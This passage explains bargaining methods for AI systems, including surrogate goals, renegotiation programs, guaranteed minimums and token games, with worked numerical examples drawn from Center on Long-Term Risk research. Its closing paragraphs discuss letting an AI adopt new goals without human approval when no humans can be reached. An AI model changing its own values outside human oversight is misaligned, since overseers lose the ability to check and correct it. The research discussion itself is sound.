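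Now suppose they have agreed in advance to simulate the war and give the whole resource to the simulated winner. Their demands still clash, but each expects a utility of 0.5. Neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's rule, though they do need to agree on who would probably have won.

### Surrogate goals

When one side threatens the other, the target can make the threat less harmful by giving its negotiator a new goal. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

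Suppose B expects A to threaten B's data centre. Before bargaining starts, B hands the negotiation to a successor that shares B's goals but also strongly dislikes the deletion of a particular worthless file. B lets A verify this. The successor must be as likely to give in to a threat against the file as to an equally credible threat against the data centre. If A would lose slightly less by deleting the file than by attacking the data centre, A does better to threaten the file. A then makes the same demand it would have made when threatening the data centre, and deletes the file if the successor refuses.

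Suppose A demands a payment of 5 and the successor pays 80 per cent of the time. Attacking the data centre would leave A worse off by 1 and B by 10, while deleting the file would leave A worse off by 0.9 and B no worse off.

| | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens the data centre | 3.80 | −6 |
| A threatens the file | 3.82 | −4 |

Both sides do better. B still pays as often as before, so the surrogate goal protects B only when A carries out the threat, and it doesn't make extortion less profitable.

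### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program is an ordinary bargaining strategy with an extra procedure for conflict. It first checks whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its original strategy. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. When that outcome is inefficient, each program proposes a replacement that would leave neither side worse off. If the proposals match, both programs carry out the replacement. Otherwise, the original outcome stands.

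The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two systems bargain over the values of a successor they will build together. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both are instead renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. This outcome is still terrible, but both prefer it to the outcome without renegotiation.

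The procedure can fail at the last step. In the war example, A might propose replacing the war with a division that gives A its Nash share of 0.601, while B proposes one that gives A 0.560. Either division would be better than war for both sides, but the proposals don't match, so the war goes ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and here it repeats the original dispute over which division is fair.

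### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues found a partial solution in which each program names a set of acceptable replacements instead of just one. In their meeting example, the first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. Suppose each assistant will accept any improvement that gives its own principal at most 3 and the other principal at most 1. The best outcome in both sets is the third slot, so the principals meet then.

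The first assistant risks little by offering this. The third slot gives the second principal 1, the same as the first slot, so the second side gains nothing by holding out for the third. If the fallback gave the second principal more than 1, its side would have a reason to refuse the first slot. If the second assistant is willing to accept the first slot, that slot is in both sets and the first principal can still get its favourite.

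A program can also make its set depend on the opponent's set. Otherwise, adding a fallback for a stubborn opponent might replace a better deal that the program would have reached with a more accommodating opponent.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a party never expects to lose by adding fallbacks of this kind. If everyone adds them, nobody ends up worse off than under its least favourite efficient outcome, which is roughly what it would have got by conceding completely. The theorem is about parties that maximise expected utility, and it has several conditions:

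- The parties know all the options and what every outcome is worth to each of them.
- They commit independently, and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.
- Each can read the other's program and tell how it would respond to different opponents.
- Neither expects the other to bargain harder because it has offered to renegotiate or has added these fallbacks.
- A party that is indifferent about adding a fallback adds it.
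- Both use the same method to choose from the outcomes they both accept, and adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone never makes that method's choice worse for anyone.
- The options vary continuously, so that a suitable fallback always exists.

The parties have to coordinate on a shared method of choosing, much as they would have to pick a programming language. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this doesn't create another bargaining problem, because a party can adjust its set to get the same result under either method and so has no reason to prefer one.

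Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure guarantees the same minimum when everyone uses it. They add a proof that, under the conditions above, each party would choose to take part.

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. In the running example, A's least favourite efficient outcome gives everything to B, so A's guaranteed minimum is 0, and B's is too. War is worth 0.25 to A and 0.354 to B, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. If war were worth −10 to each, the guarantee would rule it out. The guarantee therefore excludes any conflict that is worse than surrender for at least one side, but not a war that both sides prefer to surrender. No stronger guarantee holds in general, because for some beliefs that meet the theorem's conditions, the parties have no incentive to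 do better than the minimum.

### Do these methods avoid the question of fairness?

The Center on Long-Term Risk says safe Pareto improvements have an advantage over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions because they don't require agreement on what is fair. This is true of the guaranteed minimum, which A and B can reach while disagreeing about everything above it, but larger improvements are harder to separate from fairness.

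In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured the selection problem in random two-player games, using 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe Pareto improvements available more often and increased the total gains. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld treated this choice as a bargaining problem with the original game as the disagreement point, and judged its difficulty partly by how much of its best possible gain each player would keep under the Nash solution. Payments help the players avoid waste but also give them more ways to shift gains from one to the other.

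In their main method, the players replace a game with a "token game". For example, in a version of Chicken, two drivers can each dare or swerve. In the token game, each driver instead writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and binding agreements determine what each pair of words leads to. The table gives the payoffs in the original game, then in the token game.

| | Driver 2 dares | Driver 2 swerves |
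|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 dares | −9, −9 becomes −6, −9 | 6, 1 stays 6, 1 |
| Driver 1 swerves | 1, 5 becomes 2, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 3.6, 3 |

For instance, if driver 1 writes "swerve" and driver 2 writes "dare", they can get payoffs of 2 and 5 by having driver 1 dare, driver 2 swerve, and driver 1 pay 4. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* emphasises that outsiders can check such commitments afterwards, so a court could enforce them. Checking afterwards is a much weaker requirement than reading an opponent's code.

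Every payoff in the token game is at least as high as the matching payoff in the original game. But the drivers can be sure of benefiting only if they write down the moves they would otherwise have made. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will, because the token game changes only the zero point and unit of driver 1's utility. This assumption is a form of scale invariance, which Kalai's rule violates.

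Suppose the drivers would settle the matter with a lottery over who gets to dare, with a crash as the disagreement point.

| | Chance that driver 1 gets to dare, original game | Chance in the token game | Driver 2's payoff, original game | Driver 2's payoff, token game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75% | 75% | 2 | 2 |
| Kalai (equal gains) | 44% | 75% | 3.22 | 2 |

Under the Nash solution, driver 1 benefits and driver 2 loses nothing, but under the equal-gains rule, driver 2 loses more than a third of its payoff. This is because the token game makes a crash less bad for driver 1, so driver 1 gains less from avoiding one, and the equal-gains rule compensates driver 1 at driver 2's expense. The improvement is therefore safe for bargainers who ignore the size of each other's gains, but it may not be safe for bargainers who compare them.

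In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's schemes, the players sell a security to an outsider. In a symmetric version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two a total of 6. The security pays 24 if both drivers write "dare". In that case they avoid the crash, pay the holder, and still end up with −9 each, so their incentives don't change. If each writes "dare" one time in six, the security is worth about 0.67, and selling it at that price raises their expected total from 5.33 to 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the drivers split the proceeds equally, which is a natural choice but also a judgement about fairness. A driver who wanted a larger share could hold out for it.

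### Cheaper conflict can lead to higher demands

Safe Pareto improvements help both parties if neither changes its original strategy. But a party that expects conflict to do little harm may choose a more aggressive strategy.

In the war example, suppose A is sure that B would accept a demand of 0.56 and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B would accept 0.7.

| | A's expected utility if failure means war | A's expected utility if failure means a simulated war |
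|---|---|---|
| A demands 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A demands 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The simulation makes the higher demand worthwhile. If A's estimate is right, the option to simulate the war lowers B's expected utility from 0.663 to 0.529.

The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that parties should join such schemes only with opponents who don't raise their demands in response. It considers two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires the opponent, A, to make the same demand as it would if the other party, B, hadn't joined. Foreknowledge independence requires A to make the same demand as it would if it had known in advance that B wouldn't join. If A demands 0.7 whether or not B joins, but only because it expected B to join, it satisfies the first condition and violates the second.

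Participation independence ensures that B doesn't weaken its position by joining. But B may still face a demand that A made only because it hoped B would join. If B refuses to join, there is a 40 per cent chance of a real war over that demand. Foreknowledge independence prevents this, though it may be hard to verify what A would have done with different expectations. The Center hasn't settled which condition is necessary.

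This is one reason AI systems may have to adopt surrogate goals before making other commitments. A successor that really dislikes losing the file has as much reason to avoid provoking threats as B had when its data centre was at risk. If B sets its demands after arranging for threats to target the file, but before handing over to the successor, it has much less reason to avoid provoking them.

### What could prevent systems from using these methods?

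The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this nearly certain. Several assumptions behind the guaranteed minimum are still unsettled. The Center's unpublished work suggests that the core argument still holds when one side commits first, but it hasn't checked this carefully. It also worries that a party might set its demands by a crude test, such as whether the opponent renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against any opponent that does. The 2024 program also offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would fix this but hasn't confirmed it formally.

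Verification may be a more serious obstacle, because the theorem requires each side to know how the other's program would have responded to opponents it never met. That is plausible for a short program but much less so for a neural network. The Center is investigating whether surrogate goals could avoid the problem, since an opponent might only need to verify that a system's goals had changed.

Early decisions could also rule these methods out. A system might make a crude commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation, or its developers might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. Developers may be reluctant to grant it, because they would have to trust the system to recognise a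 genuine surrogate goal when nobody could check.
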